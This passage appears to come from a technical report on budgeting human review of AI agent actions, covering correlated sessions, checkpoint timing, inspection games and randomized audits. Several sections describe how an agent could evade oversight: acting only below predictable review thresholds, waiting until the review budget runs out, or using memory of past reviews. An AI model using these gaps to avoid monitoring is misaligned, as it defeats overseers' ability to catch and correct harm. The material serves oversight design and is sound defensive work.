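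Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on fraud detection with simulated teams of nine analysts, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The method assumes each person's error rate stays fixed up to their review limit, so it doesn't model tiredness directly. A team can still account for tiredness by setting that limit at, for instance, the 10 to 20 reviews that did best in the one-person example. DeCCaF also needs several cases to choose among at once. With blocking approval, these are available only when a queue has formed, so better matching means longer waits.

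## Actions that depend on one another

The hindsight optimum of 240 for the example day is a sum that treats each review as affecting only one action. But actions in the same session follow one plan and build on each other's results, and what the agent does next depends on the last reviewer's decision.

### How a session ties its actions together

One mistaken plan can make many actions bad. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed agent runs back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. That mistake was usually a wrong decision or an invented fact, and in 74 runs the agents reused the faulty result. In the larger of the two datasets, the median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 50-step session, those medians would put the mistake at step 9 and the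 visible failure more than 30 steps later.

A language model did the tracing, so the exact figures are uncertain. In the 88 runs where a human had labelled the decisive mistake, the model came within one step of it 59% of the time. But Wang and colleagues cite the same pattern of early errors and late symptoms from *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which people made the final decision on every label.

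Harm can also come from a sequence of actions that each look harmless. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer emails, saves them to a working file and sends a summary to the team through an outside service. Each step is normal for the task, but the summary contains raw customer data. The paper's monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations with 11.8% false alarms. A language model that judged each step alone caught 52.6% with 38.2% false alarms. When it was also given the last three actions, it caught 57.9% with 47.1% false alarms.

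The comparison favours the monitor, because the rules that defined a violation used the same record of data and tools as the monitor did. Neither the rules nor the monitor took account of what an email contained. Still, a reviewer who sees only "send email" can't tell whether it is a leak. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) adds that the evidence may lie in the user's earlier requests or in what a tool returned, so a useful review has to include the session's history, which takes longer to read.

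Finally, a review changes what comes after it. In 34 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent retried, made a new plan or responded in some other way after the mistake, but never fully removed it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind the old one, so the problem came back in another form. A reviewer who only blocks an action may therefore see a variation of it a few steps later, even if the agent isn't trying to evade review, while one who corrects the plan changes everything that follows. Either way, there is no longer a single stream of actions from which to choose the best B reviews in hindsight.

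### Stakes that escalate

The guarantee of one half that holds for independent values can fail when values are correlated. In the standard construction, the team has one review and the stakes start at 1. At each step, the stakes are multiplied by M with probability 1/M, and otherwise they drop to zero for good. If the current stake is s, reviewing now is worth s. Waiting one step is also worth s on average, because the stake becomes M·s with probability 1/M. Every stopping rule therefore earns 1 on average.

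Someone with hindsight would always pick the last step before the drop. The table shows the value of that choice with five steps and M = 10.

| Step | Stake if the session gets this far | Chance that this is the highest stake | Contribution to the hindsight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0 |
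| Total | | | 4.6 |

With n steps, the total is n − (n − 1)/M, which is close to n when M is large, so the best possible competitive ratio is about 1/n.

An agent investigating an outage might read logs, restart a service, change permissions and finally restore a database. It usually fixes the problem early and stops, but occasionally it goes on to take an action ten times as consequential. A team that can review only one action can't tell in advance which step will be the last.

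Every policy earns the same here, so the low ratio doesn't mean that the team chose badly. The gap to hindsight depends on how many times the stakes can escalate, not on how many actions the session has. If stakes range only from 1 to U, the hindsight average is at most 1 + ln U for any M, which is about 10 when U is 10,000.

Extra reviews don't necessarily help. *Prophet Inequalities with Linear Correlations and Augmentations* (Immorlica, Singla and Waggoner, 2020) uses a similar construction, then copies every step r times for a team with r reviews. The ratio stays as bad as before because the values of all the copies rise and fall together. A review team could face the same problem when many agents work from the same faulty instructions.

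### Which links leave a useful guarantee

Milder forms of dependence do less damage. The table gives the share of the hindsight average that a team with one review and n actions can secure.

| How the values are linked | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1/2 |
| A high value makes other high values less likely | 1/2 |
| All share an unknown added amount | at least 0.41 |
| Each depends on at most Δ others | 1/(3(Δ + 1)) |
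| Each is a weighted sum of hidden factors | of order 1/s |
| All share an unknown multiplier | 1/n |

The second row would cover a session with exactly one deployment. Each harmless step that the team passes over makes it more likely that the deployment is still to come, so saving the review is safer than it would be if the steps were independent.

The results for shared amounts and multipliers come from Correa and colleagues. A shared amount might be the exposure from a leaked credential, which adds the same expected harm to every action the agents take that day. The 0.41 policy reviews the first action above a threshold, or the last action if none exceeds it. No policy of this form can guarantee 0.475, and it is not known whether another kind of policy could restore the guarantee of one half.

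A shared multiplier is much worse. Suppose nobody knows how sensitive a customer's data is, and the sensitivity scales the harm of every action in the session. An action with an apparent value of 50 could be a routine one on very sensitive data or a severe one on ordinary data. Correa and colleagues construct cases where a team can learn almost nothing, even from the ratios between successive values, about whether the current one is the highest. The guarantee then falls to 1/n, which a team can get by always reviewing the step with the highest average value. But if the team records the data's sensitivity before the session starts, it can divide out the multiplier and recover the guarantee of one half, as well as slightly improve the risk score.

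In the hidden-factor model that Immorlica and colleagues analyse, a factor could be a wrong assumption in the plan or a faulty tool. In the table, s is the largest number of factors behind one action or the largest number of actions that one factor affects, whichever is smaller. Fixed thresholds fail even when both numbers are two, because a value just above the threshold may signal a far larger one at the next step. The remedy is to ignore some actions, picked at random or by a rule, so that the rest share fewer factors. The proven share is still only about 9% when each factor affects two actions.

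The guarantee in this model approaches 100% as reviews increase, but only if they far outnumber the actions that one factor affects. A plan that shapes a 50-step session is one factor affecting 50 actions. Even with a month's budget of 1,500 reviews, the error term in the formula is about 5.5 before constants, and it would have to be well below 1 for the guarantee to be useful.

The result for limited dependence allows any kind of link between an action and its Δ neighbours. In the running example, each action may depend on the other 49 in its session, so the guarantee is 1/150. The method sorts the actions into 50 groups, each with one action from every session, and selects actions only from one group chosen at random, such as the 17th step of each session. *Improved Mechanisms and Prophet Inequalities for Graphical Dependencies* (2024) accounts for the strength of the links as well as their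 number, which helps when the links are many but weak. Links within a session are often strong, so a team can do better by treating the whole session as one item. The example day then has 20 independent items, and the guarantee of one half applies again if the team can estimate the value of reviewing each session.

### One review that halts a session

The escalating session no longer looks hopeless if a review at the first step can halt it, rather than avert only that step's harm. The average stake at every step is 1, so halting before the first of n steps averts an average harm of n. No single review could avert more on average, and the team doesn't need to predict anything.

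The same applies to the example day if all ten severe actions fall in one session. Reviewing them separately takes ten reviews and averts 200. If the reviewer halts the session at the first severe action, one review averts the same 200. The other 49 reviews can go to moderate actions, for a total of 249, compared with the previous maximum of 240. The difference is larger when reviews are scarcer: a team with one review a day averts 200 instead of 20. Even reviewing 50 actions at random averts about 52 instead of about 15, because a severe action now runs only if neither it nor any earlier severe action was reviewed.

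Halting early averts more harm, but the mistake may be harder to see. If the ten severe actions are spread evenly over 50 steps, a halt before step 10 averts about 164 of the 200. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested a tool that locates the decisive error in failed coding runs. The tool found 19% to 26% of the errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run, but 54% to 57% of those near the middle. When it was wrong, it usually pointed to a step that came too late, by 14.5 steps on average. If a reviewer's catch rate followed the same pattern, a review a tenth of the way through would avert about 40 of the 200 on average, and one at the halfway point about 55.

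That comparison may be too pessimistic about early reviews, since a person can notice that a plan is wrong without finding the exact step where it went wrong. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the log contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The model they used to annotate the runs judged that an independent automatic judge reading this evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, and human review 33%. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments, but they suggest having software read whole sessions and people review the ones it flags.

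Wrongly halting a session also loses more work than wrongly blocking an action. If the team reviews all 20 sessions at the start and the reviewer wrongly halts 5% of the 19 sound ones, the team loses about one good session's work a day. Asking the agent to correct its plan is often better than ending the session.

### Diminishing returns

Once one review can halt a session, the value of reviewing an action depends on which other actions the team reviews. Let f(A) be the expected harm averted by reviewing a set of actions A. The function f is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, if adding a review to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one:

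f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C) whenever C contains A but not i.

Suppose a billing session puts 100 hours at stake and a reporting session 60, and each review averts half of the harm that remains. On its own, a review averts 50 hours in the billing session or 30 in the reporting session. If a team has two reviews to spend and ranks them by these separate values, it spends both on billing and averts 50 + 25 = 75 hours. If it uses greedy selection, it picks whichever review adds the most to those already chosen, so it reviews each session once and averts 50 + 30 = 80 hours.

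Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection of B items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the value of the best B items, as long as f is submodular and extra items never reduce it. At any point, adding the entire best set would close the gap to the optimum, so at least one of its B items would close at least 1/B of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After B choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the optimum, which is never more than 1/e.

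Greedy selection needs all the candidates at once, so it suits review after the fact. For blocking approval, a team that knows the best possible total, F, can review an action whenever doing so adds at least F/(2B). This guarantees at least F/2 in any order of arrival. If the team uses all B reviews, they add up to at least F/2. If it has reviews left over, the actions it passed over from the best set would together add less than F/2, so the reviews it did make must already total at least F/2. This rule doesn't solve the problem of the escalating session, because the best total there changes from one session to the next and the team knows only the average.

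The assumption of diminishing returns can fail when harm comes from a sequence of actions. If a reviewer can recognise a leak only by seeing both the file the agent read and the email it sent, reviewing one without the other is useless, but reviewing both is very useful. Greedy selection would then choose neither. The software can avoid this by showing the two actions together as a single review.

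### Where to put checkpoints in a long task

If a session gets several reviews, the team also has to decide when they happen. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model an agent that produces a piece of work in T stages for a person whose wishes it only partly knows. At K checkpoints, the person reads everything so far and the agent revises it. The model has three parts:

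- The expected error of a stage grows with the number of stages since the last checkpoint.
- A checkpoint reduces the error in the work since the previous one to a fixed fraction κ.
- Later checkpoints cost more, because there is more to read.

If reading took no effort, the best gaps between checkpoints would be equal, give or take one stage. When the effort rises over the task, Luo and Ding prove that each gap in the best schedule is at least as long as the one before it, so checkpoints are closest together at the start. Suppose a gap of 12 stages comes before a gap of 8. Swapping them leaves the total error unchanged but moves the checkpoint between them four stages earlier, where there is less to read. If the effort rises steeply enough, all K checkpoints belong in the first K stages. The result does not determine how long the stretch after the last checkpoint should be relative to the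 others.

Luo and Ding also give an exact algorithm for the case where error grows in proportion to the time since the last checkpoint. For 50 stages, four checkpoints, κ = 0.5 and a reading loss per stage of 0.8 times the error that one stage adds, the algorithm puts the checkpoints after stages 8, 18, 30 and 43, with a combined loss from error and reading of 237. Evenly spaced checkpoints, after stages 11, 22, 33 and 44, give a loss of 241, so the unequal gaps barely matter here. Delaying the first checkpoint matters much more, since checkpoints after stages 35, 40, 45 and 50 give a loss of 474.

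The experiments support the same conclusion. Language models served as the agent, the reviewer and the judge on 40 literature reviews and ten web pages, each built in ten stages. Quality is on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Checkpoints after stages | Literature review: quality | Literature review: tokens read | Web page: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
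| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

For the literature reviews, the schedules with checkpoints differed in quality by about as much as the standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. Late checkpoints mainly took more effort to read, which follows from how that effort is defined. For the web pages, late checkpoints clearly lowered quality, but the best schedule's lead over nearly even spacing was again within the margin of error.

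For agent oversight, the case for early checkpoints assumes that the reviewer rereads everything and that the agent can revise earlier work. If reviewers read only what is new, they read each stage up to the last checkpoint once, wherever the checkpoints are, and even spacing is best again. An agent can revise a draft but not a sent email, so a team should keep its mandatory reviews of irreversible actions wherever they fall and use the schedule for the remaining reviews. It also shouldn't rely on a single early checkpoint, because if half of all mistakes come after the first 18% of a session, a review at that point would miss them.

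### Sessions first, then actions

These results suggest allocating reviews among sessions first and then within each session. For each session, the team estimates how much harm a first review would avert, how much more a second would avert, and so on. It then assigns reviews one at a time, each to the session where the next one would avert the most additional harm. When sessions are independent and each further review of a session adds less than the one before, this method finds the best split, rather than one guaranteed only 63% of the best split's value.

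Suppose three sessions put 200, 40 and 10 at stake, and each review averts half of what remains. Successive reviews avert 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 in the largest session and 20 and 10 in the next, and the first review of the smallest averts 5. A team with five reviews averts the most by giving four to the largest session, one to the next and none to the smallest. When sessions arrive over the day, the team can compare the gain from each next review with a shadow price, as it would for single actions.

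The type of task can give a first estimate of risk. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's simulations, all 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of 157 runs of system administration and debugging. They designed the tasks to include opportunities for violations and used one model throughout, so real rates will differ. Within a session, the steps that follow access to sensitive data deserve the most attention. In the communication tasks, an agent in even a mildly risky state had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps.

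Statistics should also count sessions. If one session in 20 goes wrong and contains ten severe actions, the example day still averages ten severe actions, but about 36% of days have none and 26% have 20 or more. The standard deviation is about 10, compared with 3 for independent actions, so a reserve of reviews that assumes independence will often be too small.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of actions per session and r is the correlation between two actions in the same session. If m = 50 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so 1,000 actions give as much information about the average harm rate as roughly 170 independent ones. If r = 1, they give as much information as 20 independent actions.

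If a log of 300 actions shows no harm, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%, but only if the actions are independent. If the actions came from six complete sessions, the team can conclude only that fewer than 39% of sessions go wrong. Sixty clean sessions, or three days of traffic, would lower that limit to 4.9%. Even with random audits, a forecast for next week depends on how many separate sessions the team has seen. Sessions that share an instruction file can also fail together, so the number of sessions can overstate how much the team knows.

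## Agents that respond to how they are checked

Every rule so far takes the stream of actions as given. A team that sets its threshold from last month's log assumes that its agents would have proposed the same actions under any other threshold. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, because an agent that misreads a file path makes the same error whether or not anyone checks. It fails if the agent behaves differently when a review is likely. Training that rewards whatever passes inspection can produce this behaviour even if the agent doesn't intend it. Such behaviour may also be getting harder to catch. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

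### Why a predictable rule fails

Suppose an inspector can check three periods out of ten and always checks the second, fifth and eighth. Someone who knows this and wants to break a rule once can do so in any of the other seven periods without being caught. If the inspector picks the three periods at random instead, a violation in any given period has a 30% chance of being caught.

A threshold is just as predictable, because an action below the cut-off is never reviewed. Once agents respond to the threshold, the guarantees for known distributions and for random order no longer apply, because the stream of actions now depends on the rule. A guarantee that holds for every possible stream, such as the exponential threshold's 12%, still applies, but it is low and requires the software to value every action correctly.

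A small game shows why chance has to enter the decision. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, use these payoffs, with the individual's first and the inspector's second:

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Individual violates | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Individual complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always inspects, the individual complies, and the inspector would do better to stop. Once the inspector stops, the individual does better to violate, and the inspector would do better to start again. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. The only stable outcome is for the inspector to inspect two-thirds of the time and the individual to violate a quarter of the time, because each then does equally well with either option.

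People respond to predictable checks. Inspectors of US nursing homes usually arrive unannounced, but often on a schedule that the homes can guess. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that homes reduce their effort just after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same pattern.

Whether checks should be predictable or random depends on what effort achieves. In Ball and Knoepfle's *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, an employer inspects a worker on a long project and fires the worker if caught shirking. Predictable inspections are best when effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Reviews of agent actions exist to prevent harm, so they are closer to the breakdown case, where random inspections are best.

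### The inspection game

Arms inspectors faced the same problem during the Cold War, with a few inspections to spread over many opportunities to cheat. Dresher analysed the problem as a game, Maschler extended the analysis in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solved a more general version. The game has n periods and m inspections. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect while the inspectee decides whether to violate. The inspectee sees every past inspection and can wait for a good moment. With one intended violation, the inspector's payoffs are as follows, and the inspectee's are the opposite:

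| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Play continues with n − 1 periods and m − 1 inspections | b, and the game ends |
| Inspector doesn't inspect | Play continues with n − 1 periods and m inspections | −1 |

A successful violation is worth 1 to the inspectee, and being caught carries a penalty of b. The inspectee can violate safely if the inspections run out, and complies if there are enough left for every remaining period.

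The best inspection probability in the first period is

p = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i)·b^(m−i), summed over i from 0 to m,

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The same formula gives the probability in each later period, using the periods and inspections that are left. It makes the inspectee gain as much from violating now as from waiting.

With ten periods, three inspections and b = 1, s(10, 3) = 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 and s(9, 2) = 1 + 9 + 36 = 46. The inspector therefore inspects the first period with probability 46/176, or about 0.26. A violation in that period succeeds with probability 130/176 and fails with probability 46/176, so the inspectee gains 84/176 on average. The inspector's expected payoff is −84/176, or about −0.48. The probability of inspecting the second period falls to 9/46, or about 0.20, if the inspector inspected the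 first, and rises to 37/130, or about 0.28, if not.

| Penalty (b) | Probability of inspecting the first period | Value to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| 1 | 0.26 | −0.48 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.03 |

A larger penalty makes each inspection deter more, so the inspector can use fewer early and keep more for the end. Apart from the minus sign, the value equals the probability that the inspections run out before the last period, because an inspectee who waits for that moment does as well as one who follows any other good plan. The inspections run out early 48% of the time with a penalty of b = 1, but only 3% of the time with b = 10.

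Von Stengel proves that the inspection probabilities are the same however many violations the inspectee intends, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. They are also the same under selective feedback, when the inspector never learns what happened in periods without an inspection. A second intended violation changes only the game's value, which falls from −0.48 to −140/176, or about −0.80, when b = 1.

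### Announcing the odds

In this game, whatever one side loses the other gains. But for most inspectors, catching a violation is worse than having none to catch. In arms control, a caught violation means that the inspection regime has failed, and for a review team it may mean halted work and an investigation. Suppose the inspector's payoff is −a for a caught violation and −1 for a missed one. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the ten-period game is worth about −0.84 to the inspector under von Stengel's formulas. The value rises to −0.48 if the inspector publicly commits to the same inspection probabilities.

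The number of inspections hasn't changed, so the gain comes from a change in the inspectee's behaviour. At these probabilities the inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying, and the slightest increase in inspection makes complying better. Without a commitment, compliance can't last, because an inspector who expected it would rather save the inspection for later, and an inspectee who foresaw that would violate. A committed inspector can't make that choice, so the inspectee complies for as long as any inspections remain. In the original game, where the inspector gains whatever a caught inspectee loses, committing doesn't help the inspector.

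The commitment is to the odds of inspection, and the result of each draw stays unknown until it happens. Von Stengel describes using a roulette wheel, or another device with verifiable odds, to decide in each period whether to inspect. A review team can have its software draw a random number for each action, compare it with a published probability and log the result. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) recommends automating such choices instead of leaving them to individual security staff, whose choices would not really be random. The commitment would also fail if reviewers could skip a selected action because the agent had behaved well all week.

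*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same temptation in a model with two AI systems, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may check the answers. In equilibrium, the probability of an audit equals the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between its rewards for good and bad answers when audited. Doubling that difference halves the probability of an audit but doesn't change the share of good answers, which depends only on the auditor's own rewards. Harsher penalties therefore reduce auditing instead of improving behaviour. A team avoids this if it fixes its review probabilities in advance and doesn't lower them when few reviews find problems.

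### What counts as a penalty for an agent

It is unclear what the penalty b corresponds to when the inspectee is an AI agent. Blocking an action only removes the gain from it, which corresponds to b = 0 at most, because the agent can continue afterwards, whereas a caught violator in the game can't. Halting the session also stops the agent's other work, but this is a penalty only if the agent's behaviour depends on finishing its task.

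A penalty has a clearer meaning in training. Agarwal and colleagues penalise a model by updating its weights to make the punished behaviour less likely, so the model doesn't have to reason about being caught. They trained a small coding system this way, adjusting the rewards as the solver and auditor changed, and cut its coding hallucinations by 52% relative to their best baselines. This is evidence that such penalties can change behaviour during training, though they tested false answers rather than harmful actions. A deployed agent's weights usually stay the same after a review, so catching a harmful action has no such effect until the developer retrains the model.

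A team therefore has to plan without knowing b. The table shows the average gain for an inspectee who knows the schedule when the inspector has guessed the penalty wrongly. It uses von Stengel's schedules for ten periods and three inspections, and leaves out any loss the penalty causes the inspector.

| Schedule planned for | True penalty 0 | True penalty 1 | True penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
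| Penalty 1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Penalty 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

Planning for a penalty of 1 looks like a good compromise. It loses only 0.04 if there is no penalty and gains 0.22 if there is one. Planning for a large penalty is dangerous because the inspector holds back most early inspections, believing that a small chance of being caught is enough to deter the agent.

Deterrence is harder on the example day, when people can review only 5% of the actions. If one party controls all 1,000 actions and intends a single violation, the game's value to the team is about −0.90 when b = 1. The value rises to −0.10 only when the penalty reaches about 19 times the gain.

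The requirement rises further when reviewers miss violations. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the inspection rate at which violating stops being worthwhile as l/(λ(l + f)), where l is the gain, f the penalty and λ the chance that an inspection catches a violation. At a review rate of 5%, f must be 19 times the gain if reviewers catch everything, 39 times if they catch half, and about 146 times if they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. A team with few reviews and an uncertain penalty should therefore rely on its reviews to stop harm directly, not to deter it.

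### What an agent remembers

Running out of inspections is so damaging in the inspection game because the inspectee can count past inspections. Many AI agents start each session with no record of earlier sessions, and an agent that can't tell how much of the review budget is left can't take advantage of it running out. Other agents keep notes between sessions or read shared logs, so a team shouldn't rely on its agents forgetting past reviews.

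The inspector can instead use what *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls a "memoryless" inspection plan, in which the probability of an inspection at any moment doesn't depend on how many there have been. The simplest version is an independent draw for every action. With ten periods, a 30% chance in each and b = 1, a violation gains the inspectee 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 on average, compared with 0.48 when the inspector has exactly three inspections. Von Stengel suggests extending the game by agreeing on an overall frequency of this kind.

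This makes the workload vary from day to day, as a fixed threshold does. If each of the day's 1,000 actions has a 5% chance of review, the team will average 50 reviews a day. A team that can handle up to 65 will run out of capacity on only one or two days in 100, but a team that stops at 50 will often leave late actions with no chance of review. A high volume of requests wears reviewers down, so the average has to be well below the number they can check carefully.

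### Many copies of one model

The game has one inspectee, but a team may run 20 sessions of the same model. If the copies share a policy, meaning they would all act the same way in the same situation, each session the team checks is another chance to notice the same problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the effect of repeated audits of a company. An auditor who inspects eight of 20 controls and recognises 80% of the deficiencies in those eight has a 32% chance of finding a given deficiency in one audit and a 69% chance over three.

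A team that reviews a random 5% of actions and catches half of the harmful ones it reviews has a 2.5% chance of catching any given harmful action. If each of 20 daily sessions contains one harmful action, the team has a 40% chance of catching at least one in a day and a 78% chance within three days. If only one session a day contains a harmful action, the chance over three days is 7%.

Catching a violation is also more useful when copies share a policy, because it gives the team a reason to halt the model everywhere instead of ending one session. But sessions on the same model can behave differently when their instructions and data differ. The team is then closer to facing 20 separate inspectees, and one clean session is weak evidence about the others.

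### One rule for error and for strategy

When agents make only honest mistakes, randomising reviews is less effective than targeting them. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) find in *Nature plays with dice* that a defender with a limited budget does best to concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most effect if the threat is random, but to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site if an opponent chooses where to strike.

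Suppose a day of 1,000 actions includes 20 payments and 40 database changes, and 30 of the database changes have high risk scores. A harmful payment does 100 hours of damage, a harmful database change 50 and any other harmful action two. Honest mistakes make 0.2% of payments harmful, 0.4% of high-scoring database changes and 0.1% of everything else. If reviewers catch every harmful action and never stop a good one, a review prevents an average of 0.2 hours of damage for a payment or a high-scoring database change, 0.05 for a low-scoring database change and 0.002 for anything else.

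The table compares four ways to use 50 reviews. The last column assumes that an agent knows the odds of review, but not which actions will be drawn, and deliberately takes one harmful action where the expected damage is greatest.

| Policy | Hours saved per day from honest mistakes | Expected damage from one deliberate action, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% of all actions | 0.6 | 95 |
| The 50 most valuable reviews by score | 10 | 50 |
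| 90% of payments and high-scoring database changes, 50% of low-scoring ones | 9.25 | 25 |
| 90% of payments, 80% of all database changes | 8.8 | 10 |

Reviewing every action with the same probability does badly in both columns. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) warns that an opponent may exploit simply "rolling the dice", and that the probabilities have to reflect what is at stake. The score-based rule does best against honest mistakes but gives ten database changes no chance of review. The last policy sets the probabilities so that a deliberately harmful payment or database change would do ten hours of damage on average, the lowest worst-case average that 50 reviews can achieve.

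The 90% and 50% policy is a mixed rule that still assigns most reviews by score but gives every action that could do serious damage a real chance of being checked. Compared with pure scoring, it gives up 0.75 hours a day and halves the damage from a deliberate action. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends combining audits triggered by a monitoring threshold with random ones, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they predict scrutiny.

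How far to move towards random review depends on how likely agents are to behave strategically. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* shows how to minimise expected loss when the opponent may or may not be strategic. In the example, moving from pure scoring to the most protective policy loses 1.2 hours a day but saves 40 hours whenever an agent deliberately does harm, so the move is worthwhile if deliberate harm happens on more than 3% of days. No team has a reliable estimate of this rate, but a mixed rule limits the loss from estimating it too high or too low.

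The calculation takes the scores as fixed. Research on strategic classification studies people who make some sacrifice to change what a scoring rule measures about them, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds the risk of an audit to that setting. If agents' scores can shift this way, a team should base an action's minimum chance of review on what the action could do, such as move money or delete records, instead of on its score. Human reviewers certainly make mistakes too, and these are harder to allow for. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for several settings but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

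## Assembling a review policy and testing it

A team that uses these rules together has to split one budget between them. On the example day, with 50 reviews for 1,000 actions, it might reserve 15 reviews for severe actions, spread 30 over the moderate ones and use five as random audits.

### Building the plan

1. Take out the mandatory reviews. No team has a usable estimate of how often the worst actions are harmful, so it shouldn't leave them to a threshold. Suppose that the severe actions are the mandatory class here. About ten arrive each day, and 15 reviews cover them on roughly 95 days in 100 if they arrive independently. If they come in bunches, as the section on linked actions describes, 15 will often be too few.
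2. Set a starting threshold from the log. The log predicts about 90 moderate actions, and 30 reviews are enough for a third of them. With a short log, the team should set the threshold slightly high, because the section on past traffic shows that running out early loses more than leaving a few reviews unused.
3. Pace those 30 reviews against a spending plan. With an even plan, one review becomes available every 33 actions, and the team spends it on the next moderate action. If the morning is busier than the log predicted, the afternoon still gets its share.
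4. Keep the 15 reserved reviews for severe actions until late in the day. With 100 actions to go, the team expects one more severe action and has a 98% chance of seeing three or fewer. It can then release all but three of the reviews still in reserve.
5. Give every action that the other steps pass over a chance of about 0.5% of a random audit, which makes five audits a day. Only these reviews can show that the scores are wrong about actions the team trusts. They lower the best possible total from 240 to about 235, or 2%. Collecting 300 audits takes 60 days, after which a clean record would limit the harm rate among unreviewed actions to about 1%.
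6. Cap each reviewer's load. In the section on tired reviewers, one person did best with 10 to 20 reviews a day, so 50 reviews need three to five people. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend a separate cap for each level of risk.

If agents could learn the plan, the team should choose among moderate actions by a random draw instead of always taking the next one.

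### When the reviews run out

On some days the reviews will run out anyway. The software must then let the next action run, refuse it, or hold it until a reviewer is free. As before, letting it run has an expected loss of p·L from lasting harm, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)·G from stopping a good action. The expected loss from holding it overnight is the sum of the losses from harm and mistaken refusals that remain after a review, the loss from the delay, and the shadow price of one of tomorrow's reviews.

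The table applies this to the configuration change and the email of customer records from the section on valuing a review, and to an agent's request to overwrite a shared code branch. The overwrite has a 20% chance of causing 60 hours of lasting harm, and refusing a good one loses three hours. The reviewer catches 80% of bad overwrites and stops 5% of good ones. Waiting overnight loses 0.2 hours, and tomorrow's shadow price is one hour.

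| Action | Let it run | Refuse it | Hold it until tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration change | **0.6** | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Email of customer records | 4.0 | 9.8 | **3.7** |
| Overwriting the shared branch | 12.0 | **2.4** | 3.7 |

No single default suits all three. A team that hasn't estimated these numbers can allow reversible actions and hold or refuse irreversible ones. It should avoid letting everything through once the review budget runs out, because an agent that can tell when that happens could wait until then to take a harmful action.

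Held actions also use up later budgets. Holding ten actions a day takes up a fifth of the next day's reviews, and a team that holds more than it can absorb builds a backlog that never clears. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that the team must decide whether to pause only the held action, the session or every agent. If the agent keeps working, a refusal may come after later steps have built on the action. If everything stops, one doubtful email holds up unrelated work. The software should also reject stale approvals, since someone may approve a deletion at nine without knowing that a colleague changed the files overnight.

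In unattended runs, where there may be nobody to ask, Claude Code ends the process when Anthropic's automatic check reaches its limit on blocked actions. A less drastic option is to act before the review budget runs out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest slowing the agents down, pausing low-priority ones or adding reviewers.

Whatever the rule, the log should record why it applied. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that sends a case to a person either because it is confident that a specialist should look or only because it has used up its budget of model calls. The system doesn't yet show the reviewer which reason applied, which would help them. For the same reason, a review team's log should distinguish actions held because they looked dangerous from those held because no reviewer was free.

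### Competing policies on three days

The table compares the plan with simpler policies. The first column shows an ordinary day, with actions arriving in random order. The other two show stress runs, in which the team deliberately changes the traffic. One run puts the ten severe actions last, and the other has twice as many moderate actions as expected from the log.

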